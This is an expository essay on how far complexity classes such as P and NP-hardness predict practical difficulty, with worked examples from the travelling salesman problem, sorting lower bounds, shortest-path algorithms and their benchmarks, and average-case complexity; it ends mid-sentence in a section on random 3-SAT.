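# Computational complexity as evidence of practical difficulty

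## What a complexity class says about a problem

Computational complexity theory is the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by how fast the time and memory needed to solve them grow with input size. It came out of computability theory, the study of which questions a mechanical procedure can answer given unlimited time, which Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others began in the 1930s. By the 1960s, people wanted digital computers to produce schedules, routes and circuit designs, and a procedure that worked only in principle was of little use. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns gave the first systematic definitions of the time and memory a computation uses in 1965. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists classifying and comparing "the practical difficulty of solving problems" as one of the field's main goals.

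Practical difficulty here means the time, memory, money and effort it takes to get a useful answer to the instances people actually have. A complexity class is a mathematical category and does not measure this. Experts in complexity theory disagree about whether someone who learns that a problem belongs to a particular class should expect trouble in practice. The question matters beyond practical tasks such as planning delivery routes, because some writers have also drawn conclusions from complexity results about the limits of human and artificial intelligence.

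### Problems, instances and growth

In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the input is a list of cities, the distance between each pair of them and a limit on total distance. The question is whether some round trip visits every city exactly once and stays within the limit. This general question, which has infinitely many possible inputs, is a problem, and one particular map with its limit is an instance of it.

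Four cities A, B, C and D are separated by distances AB 3, BC 4, CD 5, DA 6, AC 7 and BD 8. There are only three different round trips, with lengths 18 (A–B–C–D–A), 23 and 25, so the answer to whether any trip fits the budget is yes for a budget of 20 and no for a budget of 17. Complexity theorists study how the time or memory a general method needs grows with the size of the input. They don't assess the difficulty of a single instance like this one, because a program that simply prints "yes" solves the version with a budget of 20 at once.

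Input size is the length of the input when written down. For the traveling salesman problem, the number of cities is a good enough substitute. The definition matters more for problems about numbers. Finding the factors of a number x by dividing it by every smaller number takes about x divisions, which is far more than the number of digits in x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a binary number of only 60 digits exceeds the age of the universe in seconds.

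The obvious algorithm for the travelling salesman problem computes the length of the tour for every ordering of the cities. For n cities there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings. Richard Bellman found a faster algorithm in 1962. If two partial routes start in the same city, pass through the same set of cities and end in the same city, any way of completing the tour adds the same distance to both, so the algorithm can discard the longer one. It works up from small sets of cities to large ones and keeps only the shortest partial route for each set and end city. This takes about 2ⁿ·n² steps, because there are 2ⁿ sets, up to n end cities for each, and up to n candidates for the city just before the end.

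The table below gives approximate running times at a billion steps per second. The n³ column is only for comparison, because no known algorithm solves this problem in n³ steps.

| Cities | n³ steps | 2ⁿ·n² steps (Bellman) | n! steps (every ordering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 0.1 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 0.4 seconds | 77 years |
| 40 | 64 microseconds | 20 days | 3 × 10³¹ years |
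| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 130,000 years | 3 × 10⁶⁵ years |

Theorists express growth in big-O notation. A running time g(n) is in O(f(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Both constants can be arbitrarily large, so 500n² + 3 is in O(n²). But n³/1000 is not, even though it is smaller than n² for every n below 1,000. By convention, g(n) is the worst-case running time, which is the most steps taken on any instance of size n.

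Bellman's result is an upper bound, meaning that some algorithm needs at most about 2ⁿ·n² steps. A lower bound applies to every algorithm of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, and is much harder to prove. Any algorithm for the travelling salesman problem must at least read the distances, which gives a lower bound of roughly n² steps. Nobody has come close to closing the enormous gap between the two bounds.

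Both kinds of bound assume a model of computation, which specifies the operations an algorithm may use and how much time or memory each takes. The traditional choice is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves one cell at a time. A random access machine, which can fetch any item in its memory in a single step, is closer to a real computer.

### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time when a suitable certificate is given. The salesman's problem is in NP, with the tour as the certificate. To confirm that a trip of length 20 or less exists, one can add the four distances in A–B–C–D–A. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for no-answers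 that works in general.

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", but it is commonly misread as "non-polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need the certificate. It is therefore mildly encouraging to learn that a problem is in NP, and discouraging to learn that it is NP-hard.

That label rests on reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. For example, the Hamiltonian cycle problem is to decide whether a round trip of n towns can visit each town once using only direct roads, which connect some pairs of towns but not others. It reduces to the travelling salesman problem with the same towns, a distance of 1 between towns joined by a direct road and 2 between all other pairs, and a budget of n. A tour has n legs,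 so it stays within the budget exactly when every leg follows a direct road. A fast algorithm for the travelling salesman problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that this is true of SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A year later Richard Karp used chains of reductions from SAT to show that 20 more problems are NP-hard, including the road-map problem. The recipe above reduces the road-map problem to the salesman's problem, so the salesman's problem is NP-hard too. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore mean that every problem in NP is also in P.

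Nobody has proved that the travelling salesman problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. This would follow from P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nearly everyone in the field believes. The main evidence for it is the long failure to find a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Reductions strengthen this evidence because a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, so researchers in scheduling, logic, graph theory and circuit design have in effect been looking for the same thing. Some hardness results don't depend on the conjecture. For chess on an n-by-n board, under suitable rules, theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide who wins. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether the travelling salesman problem requires exponential time, because a running time such as n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial but far slower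 than 2ⁿ.

### The Cobham–Edmonds thesis

Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds both proposed in 1965 that the feasible problems are the ones in P. This idea, called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, connects these definitions to practice. Its usual form is that a function is feasibly computable if and only if some machine in a reasonable model of computation computes it in time O(nᵏ) for some fixed k.

Theorists equate feasibility with polynomial time partly because the class P does not depend on the choice of machine. Simulating a random access machine on a Turing machine can cube the running time. If the limit of feasibility were n³, a problem that takes n² steps on the first machine might take n⁶ on the second and no longer count as feasible. The cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so P is the same for both machines. Polynomial algorithms also benefit more from faster hardware. In the same amount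 of time, a machine a thousand times faster lets an n³ algorithm handle inputs ten times as large, whereas a 2ⁿ algorithm can increase n by only about ten.

Experience also supported Edmonds's proposal. He made it in a paper on matching, the task of pairing things off (candidates with jobs, say). There he gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of the problem that might have seemed to require a search through all the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues more generally that when people can solve a problem for all the instances they care about, it is typically because someone has found a polynomial algorithm, and that when they can't, typically nobody has found one.

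The objections are nearly as old as the thesis. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ or 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n steps runs in polynomial time but is useless. One that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential but faster than an n² algorithm until the input size passes about 50 million. Defenders reply that such running times mostly appear in examples invented to make the objection. The polynomial algorithms found for problems people wanted to solve tend to have small exponents, and large exponents tend to come down. The first polynomial-time test for prime numbers, by Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, had an exponent of about 12 in its original analysis, and a later variant by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance has one of about 6. This reply seems right, but it is a generalisation from experience, and no theorem prevents a useful problem from having n⁵⁰ as its best possible running time.

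Other objections are harder to dismiss because they concern problems that people meet every day. SAT is NP-hard, yet programs solve many large instances quickly. Some NP-hard optimisation problems have fast algorithms whose answers are always within a fixed factor of the best one. Peter Shor's algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, which no known algorithm does on an ordinary one. A defender of the thesis can answer the last case by replacing P with BQP, the class of yes-or-no problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with small error. In the other two cases, the defender has to concede that the thesis is about exact answers to every instance, while people often want only approximate answers or answers to particular instances.

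### How much evidence a label is

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern took these objections a good deal further in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which seems to date from around 2016, with later additions. The essay argues against the claim that complexity will keep artificial intelligence weak, but concludes more generally that complexity classes "offer little guidance about the capabilities of humans, AIs, or other agents". According to a footnote, all tutorials on the subject first explain why complexity is important and then why it is not. *10 quick takes about AGI* more bluntly claims that the theory has nothing practical to offer about the bounds on AI or human abilities.

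In an online discussion of Gwern's essay, the opening post claimed that learning a problem's complexity class is approximately no evidence for any practical conclusion. A commenter who liked the essay disputed this, arguing that two closely related quantities usually carry some information about each other, unless they happen to be uncorrelated or someone is arranging the cases to mislead. For example, the commenter said, learning that sorting a list takes O(n log n) steps is good evidence that sorting is easy, and learning that simulating quantum mechanics is not in P is good evidence that it is hard. The commenter considered the class a fair rule of thumb with many exceptions, and a better one when it describes the average-case complexity of an approximate answer (the steps needed on typical inputs) rather than the worst-case complexity of an exact one. The poster then withdrew the strong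 claim and defended a weaker one.

The commenter had the stronger argument, but the quantum example needs a correction. Theorists believe but have not proved that no ordinary computer can simulate every quantum system in polynomial time. *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* mostly agrees with Gwern but takes a position in between, describing complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances".

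The usual measure of how strongly a complexity label indicates practical difficulty is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of practically hard problems that carry the label divided by the share of practically easy problems that carry it. Once a problem's label is known, the odds that the problem is hard are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a label with a ratio of 1 is no evidence.

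In an invented example, a planning department has met 1,000 problems, of which 300 were hard in practice and 700 were easy. NP-hard problems make up 240 (80%) of the hard ones and 140 (20%) of the easy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. Before anyone looks up a new problem's complexity class, the odds that it is hard are 300 to 700, a probability of 30%. Learning that it is NP-hard raises the odds to 240 to 140, a probability of about 63%. The department would still be wrong more than a third of the time if it gave up on every NP-hard problem.

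Now suppose that 490 of the 700 easy problems are NP-hard, because nearly everything planners do is NP-hard when stated in full generality. The ratio falls to 80/70, about 1.14, and the probability rises only from 30% to 33%. In this department, the original post would have been nearly right. So who is right depends largely on how often easy problems are NP-hard, which will vary between lines of work.

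The example also shows why the commenter's refinement helps. Suppose the first department uses a narrower label for problems that are NP-hard and for which there is strong evidence that even approximate answers to typical instances are infeasible to compute. If 120 of the 300 hard problems and 7 of the 700 easy ones have this label, the ratio is now 40% to 1%, or 40, and the probability that a labelled problem is hard rises to 94%. But results of this narrower kind are scarcer, so for most problems nobody can look the label up.

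### From a theorem to a forecast

The argument from "the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard" to "this firm will not get good delivery routes" has six steps, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

1. From conjecture to fact. The theorem is that a fast algorithm for the salesman would give one for everything in NP. To conclude that there is no fast algorithm one has to add P ≠ NP.
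2. From the model of computation to real machines. The bound is for an idealised machine with a fixed list of operations. The firm may have other hardware, and Shor's algorithm is a reminder that a different list of operations can matter by more than a polynomial.
3. From asymptotic growth to actual sizes. Big-O statements are about all n beyond some n₀, and they leave out constant factors. A van with 15 stops is a small instance, and Bellman's algorithm disposes of it in a fraction of a second.
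4. From the worst case to the instances met. NP-hardness means that some instances are hard if P ≠ NP, for example those that encode awkward road maps by way of the reduction above. If the firm's customers all live around the shore of a round lake, the best tour follows the shore.
5. From exact answers to good-enough ones. The theorem is about deciding whether a tour within the budget exists. A dispatcher who gets a tour 2% longer than the best possible one will probably never find out.
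6. From the formal problem to the real task. The firm wants its parcels delivered at a tolerable cost. It can split the round between two vans, move a customer to Thursday or open a second depot, and none of these options appears in the definition of the problem. The difference can also run the other way, since real rounds come with traffic and delivery windows that the formal problem leaves out.

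When one of the first five steps fails, the problem usually turns out to be easier in practice than its class suggests. Arguing from an upper bound that a problem is easy takes fewer steps. If a polynomial-time algorithm is known, the argument needs no unproven conjecture, the worst-case guarantee covers every instance the firm will meet, and an exact answer is also a good-enough one. The only things left to check are the machine, the actual instance sizes and how well the formal problem fits the real task. Other things being equal, "this problem is in P" is therefore a safer basis for a practical forecast than "this problem is NP-hard", and the commenter's two examples, sorting and quantum simulation, do not support forecasts equally well.

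## Sorting: a proved lower bound and actual running times

Sorting, or putting a list of items in order, was the commenter's example of a problem whose complexity predicts its practical difficulty well. It is a good test because neither its upper nor its lower bound depends on a conjecture. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the two by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. It needs at most about n log₂ n comparisons for n items. Theorists have proved that no algorithm that sorts only by comparing items can guarantee far fewer.

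### The comparison lower bound

The proof covers algorithms that learn about the items only by comparing two at a time. Given three different items a, b and c, such an algorithm might first compare a with b. If a is smaller, it might then compare b with c, and if b is smaller than c, the order is clear. If c is smaller than b, it still has to compare a with c. Every algorithm of this kind corresponds to a decision tree, a diagram in which each comparison is a fork with two branches and each finished run is a leaf, and the bound comes from counting the leaves.

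1. If the n items are all different, they can arrive in n! orders.
2. Two different orders cannot lead to the same leaf. Runs that end at the same leaf have had the same answers all along, so the algorithm has moved the items around in the same way, and one rearrangement cannot sort two different orders. The tree therefore has at least n! leaves.
3. Each comparison has two outcomes, so a tree in which no run takes more than d comparisons has at most 2ᵈ leaves.
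4. It follows that 2ᵈ ≥ n!, and so d ≥ log₂(n!).

For three items, log₂ 6 is about 2.6, so at least one input order takes three comparisons. For large n, log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n − 1.443n by Stirling's approximation. For a million items, this is 19.93 million minus 1.44 million, or about 18.5 million comparisons.

Merge sort never needs more than 18,951,425 comparisons for a million items, which is 2.5% above the lower bound. Merge-insertion sort, which Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, lowers this maximum to about 18.6 million. It has no practical importance because the extra time it spends moving items exceeds the time it saves on comparisons.

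The bound comes close to holding for almost every input order, not just a few awkward ones. Because each comparison has two possible results, an algorithm can sort at most 2ᵈ different orders using d or fewer comparisons. For a million items, it can therefore finish within 18 million comparisons for at most one order in 2^488,000.

The proof assumes that all n! orders can occur and that the output must be exactly right. It counts only comparisons and ignores all other operations. Its most important assumption is that an algorithm can learn the order of the items only by comparing them. Peter Høyer, Jan Neerbek and Yaoyun Shi proved in 2001 that, under this restriction, even a quantum computer needs on the order of n log n comparisons.

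### Sorting without comparisons

Counting sort breaks the restriction because it never compares two records and instead uses each record's key (the number to sort by) as an address in memory. Suppose six records have the keys 2, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1. The algorithm first counts how often each key occurs: 0 twice, 1 once, 2 twice and 3 once. It then adds up the counts to find that the 0s start at position 1, the 1s at position 3, the 2s at position 4 and the 3s at position 6. Finally, it goes through the records again and writes each to the next free position for its key, which gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3. Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026) use the method as a building block in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* and give its running time as O(p + k) for p records with keys below k.

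Counting sort needs a lot of memory when k, the number of possible keys, is large. A million 32-bit keys take up 4 megabytes, but counters for all 2³² possible keys would take up about 17 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Radix sort avoids this by running counting sort on one part of the key at a time, starting with the least significant part. With the numbers 42, 17, 13 and 47, a pass on the last digit gives 42, 13, 17, 47, and a pass on the first digit then gives 13, 17, 42, 47. This works because counting sort keeps records with equal keys in their existing order, so the second pass leaves 13 ahead of 17.

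Radix sort can treat each of the million 32-bit keys as two 16-bit digits. It then needs only 65,536 counters, about a quarter of a megabyte, plus a second 4-megabyte array to write into. Each pass reads every key, runs through the counters and writes every key, so the two passes take about 4.1 million steps.

This doesn't contradict the proof. Writing a record to one of 65,536 places is a step with 65,536 possible outcomes, whereas a comparison has two. One such step can distinguish as many cases as 16 comparisons, so the same counting argument gives a lower bound of only 18.5 million / 16, or about 1.2 million steps.

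Theorists usually study integer sorting on a machine that handles a word of a fixed number of bits in one step, and they assume that each key fits in one word. Radix sort takes O(n) time if the word length is at most a constant multiple of log₂ n, but needs more passes for longer words. The strongest bounds that hold for every word length date from 2002. A deterministic algorithm by Yijie Han takes O(n log log n) time, and a randomised one by Han and Mikkel Thorup takes O(n√(log log n)) expected time. Nobody has proved that linear time is impossible. For a million items, log₂ log₂ n is 4.3 and its square root is 2.1, so constant factors can easily outweigh the difference between these bounds.

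A change of model can matter as much for related tasks. Checking a list for duplicates also takes on the order of n log n comparisons, but a program that computes a storage address from each item, and compares only items with the same address, does it in linear expected time.

### Partly sorted lists and real processors

Gwern treats counting sort and radix sort as examples of giving up generality for speed, and adds Timsort, which exploits the fact that many lists are already partly sorted. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002. It looks for runs, which are stretches that already ascend or descend, and reverses the descending ones. It lengthens very short runs by inserting the next few items into their sorted positions, then merges neighbouring runs. If one run keeps supplying the smaller item during a merge, Timsort jumps ahead in that run by growing steps instead of comparing item by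 item.

On a list of a million items already in order, Timsort makes 999,999 comparisons. Re-sorting such a list after adding a hundred new entries at the end takes only a few thousand more. The lower bound allows savings like this on at most a tiny fraction of the possible orders, as the 2^488,000 figure shows. Timsort does well because the lists people actually sort fall in that fraction far more often than randomly ordered lists would.

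A sort's running time also depends on factors that the proof leaves out. A processor can fetch an item from its cache, a small and fast store, in about a nanosecond, but fetching from main memory can take a hundred times as long. The processor also predicts the result of each comparison and starts on the next instructions before the comparison finishes. A wrong prediction wastes roughly 5 nanoseconds.

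An algorithm close to the lower bound gets almost one bit of information from each comparison, so the outcome is close to a coin toss and the processor mispredicts it about half the time. Over 18.5 million comparisons, these mispredictions add very roughly 50 milliseconds, more than the comparisons themselves would take. Radix sort avoids these mispredictions, but when it scatters records over 65,536 places, many of its writes miss the cache. Splitting the keys into four 8-bit digits takes about twice as many steps but can still be faster, because there are only 256 places to write to.

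### Which bound makes sorting easy

The O(n log n) running time that the commenter cited is an upper bound, and one can soundly infer from it that sorting is easy. At a billion steps per second, n log₂ n steps take 20 milliseconds for a million items and 30 seconds for a billion.

The lower bound adds nothing to this argument. Sorting would be just as easy if nobody had proved the bound, which on its own is compatible with sorting needing 2ⁿ steps. The bound does support the forecast that no comparison sort will ever save more than 2.5% of merge sort's worst-case comparisons on a million items, which is useful to anyone thinking of looking for a better one. Radix sort can sort faster than n log n, although people sometimes conflate the two claims and conclude that nothing can.

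Of the six steps from a theorem to a forecast, the step from conjecture to fact requires no unproved assumption here, because the lower bound is a theorem. The inference fails at the next step, from the model of computation to real machines.

### Growth rates and running times

Growth rates can mislead even when the model is right. Suppose one algorithm for a problem takes 2^(n/100) steps and another takes n⁵. Under the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, only the second counts as feasible. The table gives their running times at a billion steps per second.

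| n | 2^(n/100) steps | n⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 nanoseconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 13 days | 99 years |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10¹³ years | 3,200 years |

At n = 1,000, the exponential algorithm takes 1,024 steps and the polynomial one takes 10¹⁵. Their step counts become equal near n = 6,300, where each algorithm needs about 10¹⁹ steps, or about 300 years. The exponential algorithm is therefore the better choice for practically every instance anyone could solve with either.

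Theorists have also found algorithms whose better growth rate saves time only on inputs larger than anyone meets in practice. The standard example is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, though it needs 18 additions instead of four. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can apply the method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, and the total work grows only as about n^2.81. A single application reduces the combined number of additions and multiplications once n is above 15. On real machines the extra additions require extra memory accesses, and the break-even size is more often in the hundreds or thousands. Some programs do use Strassen's method for large matrices.

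Later algorithms have lowered the exponent to about 2.37, but they rely on identities for enormous blocks and have very large constant factors. For matrices with 100,000 rows, going from Strassen's exponent to 2.37 divides the running time by about 150 if constant factors are ignored, so an algorithm whose constant factor is more than 150 times Strassen's would still be slower. Such a matrix already holds ten billion numbers. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan call such algorithms "galactic", because they would be faster only on inputs too large for any computer on Earth.

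Defenders reply that such cases are rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* reports that very few problems with a known polynomial-time algorithm still lack a reasonable one after further work, where "reasonable" means, for example, a constant factor below 1,000 and an exponent below 7. These limits are generous. An algorithm that takes 999·n⁶ steps meets both, yet at a billion steps per second it needs about 12 days for n = 100 and more than 30,000 years for n = 1,000.

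The reply also doesn't address the exponential side of the comparison. The exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, implies that SAT on formulas with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some positive constant ε. The hypothesis sets no minimum for ε, so a running time of 2^(n/100) would be consistent with it.

### The sorting barrier for shortest paths

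A recent result about finding routes involves both the lower bound and the constant factors. The single-source shortest path problem is to find the distance from one starting point to every other point in a network of n vertices (such as junctions) and m edges (such as roads), each with a non-negative length. Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm keeps a provisional distance for every vertex. It repeatedly picks the unfinished vertex with the smallest provisional distance, marks that distance as final and uses it to update the neighbours. The distance can be final because any other route to that vertex would have to pass through another unfinished vertex at least as far away. With a data structure that Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan invented in the 1980s, the algorithm runs in O(m + n log n) time.

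Dijkstra's algorithm finishes the vertices in order of distance, so it sorts them. If the network is a star, with the starting point joined directly to every other vertex, the algorithm sorts n arbitrary lengths, and the comparison lower bound applies. This doesn't imply the same bound for the shortest path problem itself, which requires only the distances, not their order. As Gholami and Hajiaghayi point out, the distances in a star can be read straight off the edges. For decades, though, many researchers believed that this "sorting barrier" held for the problem itself.

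Thorup avoided the barrier in 1999 with a linear-time algorithm for undirected networks (those without one-way edges) whose lengths are whole numbers. Like radix sort, it works on the numbers themselves. Researchers could not extend such methods to arbitrary lengths, and Ran Duan of Tsinghua University told Quanta Magazine that research then "stopped for a very long time". *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave a deterministic algorithm that uses only comparisons and additions and takes O(m·(log n)^(2/3)) time on any network with non-negative lengths, including networks with one-way edges. On sparse networks, where m is a small multiple of n, this grows more slowly than n log n. Dijkstra's algorithm remains optimal for listing the vertices in order of distance, as Bernhard Haeupler and four co-authors proved in 2024.

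The new algorithm, known as BMSSP (for bounded multi-source shortest path), saves time on the frontier, a set of vertices such that the shortest route to every unfinished vertex passes through a finished member of the set. The frontier can contain a large share of the network, and Dijkstra's algorithm pays about log n steps for each vertex it takes out in order. BMSSP thins it out first:

1. For k rounds it updates distances along the edges leading out from the frontier, without putting anything in order. This finishes every vertex whose shortest route from the frontier has fewer than k edges.
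2. Any vertex still unfinished lies beyond a frontier vertex with at least k vertices on the routes branching out from it. At most one in k of the vertices under consideration can be of this kind, and only these "pivots" stay in the frontier.
3. The algorithm splits the remaining work into ranges of distance and treats each range in the same way.

The number k is the cube root of log₂ n, rounded down. For 33 million vertices, log₂ n is 25, so k is 2. If the constant factors are equal, the two growth rates imply a speed-up of at most about 2.9 at this size.

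For *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) wrote both algorithms in C++ and found Dijkstra's faster in every test. These are their results on the largest networks of each kind.

| Network | Vertices | Dijkstra | BMSSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse random | 33 million | 22 s | 84 s |
| US roads | 23 million | 4 s | 19 s |
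| Grid, geometric lengths | 16 million | 2.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Grid, random lengths | 16 million | 7 s | 23 s |

They had given BMSSP a fair test. The algorithm often has to find the k-th smallest number in a list, and they replaced the original paper's suggested method with another linear-time method that was about ten times faster in published benchmarks. They also skipped a step, required by the proof, that rebuilds the network so that no vertex has more than two outgoing edges. The step does not change the growth rate, but on a random network of 8 million vertices it raised the running time from 15 seconds to 183. For Dijkstra's algorithm, they used a simple binary heap instead of Fredman and Tarjan's structure because the binary heap is often faster in practice, despite its weaker bound.

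Valko, Paranjpe and Marx Gómez (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network*, got a similar result on five snapshots of a payment network built on Bitcoin. Each snapshot had between 4,000 and 16,000 vertices. In its best result, BMSSP took nearly twice as long as Dijkstra's algorithm.

Gromov and Nesterov (2026), in *On the Efficiency of Bounded Multi-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, disagree. In their tests on networks of up to 100,000 vertices, BMSSP was slower than Dijkstra's algorithm on simple paths and cycles but faster on dense random networks and lattices. The theorem probably doesn't explain the faster results. Its advantage is for sparse networks, and on sufficiently dense ones Dijkstra's algorithm already runs in time proportional to m, which BMSSP's bound doesn't match. Differences between the programs are the likelier explanation,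 since Gromov and Nesterov replaced BMSSP's special data structure with an ordinary hash table, and Castro and colleagues found that BMSSP was slower than Dijkstra's algorithm on much larger grids.

The bounds have kept improving. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, reached O(n√(log n · log log n)) for sparse networks. With all constant factors set to 1, this is smaller than n·(log n)^(2/3) only above about 10²⁹⁶ vertices, apart from networks with a handful of vertices. In a preprint, Gholami and Hajiaghayi claim a nearly linear expected time of O(m + n log log log n) for undirected networks. Their main construction assumes that the number of vertices exceeds the 64th power of its own logarithm, which first happens at around 10¹⁷⁷ vertices. The algorithm treats any smaller network, which includes every network that exists, as having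 constant size and runs an ordinary search on it.

Castro and colleagues also estimated how large a network would have to be for BMSSP to run faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. If Dijkstra's algorithm takes c₁·n·log₂ n time and BMSSP takes c₂·n·(log₂ n)^(2/3), BMSSP is faster once log₂ n exceeds (c₂/c₁)³. From measurements on sparse random networks, they estimated c₂/c₁ at about 8.9, which means a network of some 10²¹⁰ vertices. The lowest value in any of their confidence intervals is 10⁶⁷ vertices.

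These figures are extremely sensitive to the ratio, because the exponent is the ratio cubed. At a ratio of 4 the crossover comes at 2⁶⁴ vertices, and at a ratio of 3 it comes at 2²⁷, or 134 million, only four times the size of the largest network in the tests. Making BMSSP three times faster would bring it roughly level with Dijkstra's algorithm on large sparse networks, but the growth rates can't be used to tell whether that is possible. Dijkstra's own algorithm ran in O(n²) time at first, and according to Valko and colleagues, Donald Johnson didn't speed it up with a priority queue until 1977.

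## Worst-case and average-case difficulty

Quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1961, is usually faster than merge sort, as Gwern notes, but its worst case is far worse. It takes the first item in the list as a pivot, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind it, and sorts each of the two parts in the same way. If the list is already in order, every pivot is the smallest item left, so each pass shortens the list left to sort by only one item. That takes (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about n²/2. For a million items, this is about 500 billion comparisons, which would take more than eight minutes at a billion per second.

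Quicksort takes far less time on a randomly ordered list. It compares the two items that belong in positions i and j of the sorted list only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them, because a pivot from in between would send them to different parts. Each of the j − i + 1 items from i to j is equally likely to become a pivot first, so the probability of a comparison is 2/(j − i + 1). Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives an average of about 2n ln n comparisons for large n, or 1.39 n log₂ n. Smaller terms bring the average for a million items down to 24.8 million comparisons, or 25 milliseconds.

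Worst-case complexity is the largest number of steps T(x) on any instance x of a given size. Average-case complexity is the sum of p(x)·T(x) over the same instances, where p(x) is the probability of meeting x. The average is undefined until p is specified. The figure of 24.8 million assumes that all n! orders are equally likely. If one list in a hundred is already sorted and the rest are random, the average rises to 5 billion comparisons, about 200 times as many.

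Programmers can avoid this by having quicksort choose its pivots at random. It then takes an average of 24.8 million comparisons on every list, where the average is over the program's own random choices, so nobody can slow it down by choosing a bad list. Most problems have no such remedy. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, gave two reasons why an algorithm's average running time over a distribution of inputs is a poor guide to a problem's real difficulty. A better algorithm may exist, and the inputs people meet rarely follow a distribution that anyone can write down. He wanted a theory of how hard a problem is for every possible algorithm on a given distribution. Leonid Levin had begun such a theory in the 1980s.

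### Levin's definition of easy on average

Whether an algorithm's expected running time is polynomial can depend on the machine, unlike membership in P, so polynomial expected time fails as a definition of "fast on average", although it seems the natural one. Impagliazzo repeats the usual example, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of inputs and n steps on the rest. Its expected time is about n + 1. On a machine that squares all running times, it takes 4ⁿ steps on the rare inputs and n² on the others, for an expected time of about n² + 2ⁿ. At n = 50, the expected time rises from 51 steps to about 10¹⁵. Oded Goldreich, in *Notes on Levin’s Theory of Average-Case*, also considers the definition inadequate.

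Levin calls a running time T polynomial on average if there is a constant ε > 0 for which the expected value of T^ε is O(n). If T meets this definition, so does T², because ε can be halved. The algorithm in the example therefore counts as fast on average on both machines, even though its expected time on the slower one is exponential.

Impagliazzo thinks the definition makes more sense as a trade-off between time and failures. Suppose a solver takes T steps on a random instance, and the expected value of √T is n. Then √T can exceed n/δ on at most a fraction δ of instances, so a solver that gives up after (n/δ)² steps fails on no more than that fraction. With n = 100, a solver needs 10⁸ steps to handle 99% of instances and 10¹⁶ to handle all but one in a million. Finding an instance that takes the solver T steps by random sampling therefore takes at least some fixed power of T, up to factors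 polynomial in n. In this sense, a problem is easy on average if nobody can find hard instances much faster than the solver can solve them.

### Random 3-SAT

Early evidence that random SAT instances are easy, and that only contrived ones are hard, came from a distribution of formulas that were easy to satisfy. In 1979 Allen Goldberg found that a simple backtracking procedure solves random formulas from this distribution in polynomial time on average. Four years later John Franco and Marvin Paull showed that almost all of these formulas had so many satisfying assignments that a few random guesses would find one.

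Researchers then turned to random 3-SAT. A clause in a 3-SAT formula is a condition like "x is true or y is false or z is true", and the formula is true if all its clauses are. A program generates a random formula by picking three variables at random for each clause and negating each with probability one half. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque (1992) generated formulas of up to 50 variables with different numbers of clauses. They tested each one for satisfiability with the Davis–Putnam procedure, which sets one variable at a time, simplifies the formula and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The procedure took few steps when there were few clauses per variable, because nearly any choice led to a solution. It also took relatively few when there were many, because contradictions appeared early. The number of steps peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where roughly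 half the formulas were satisfiable.

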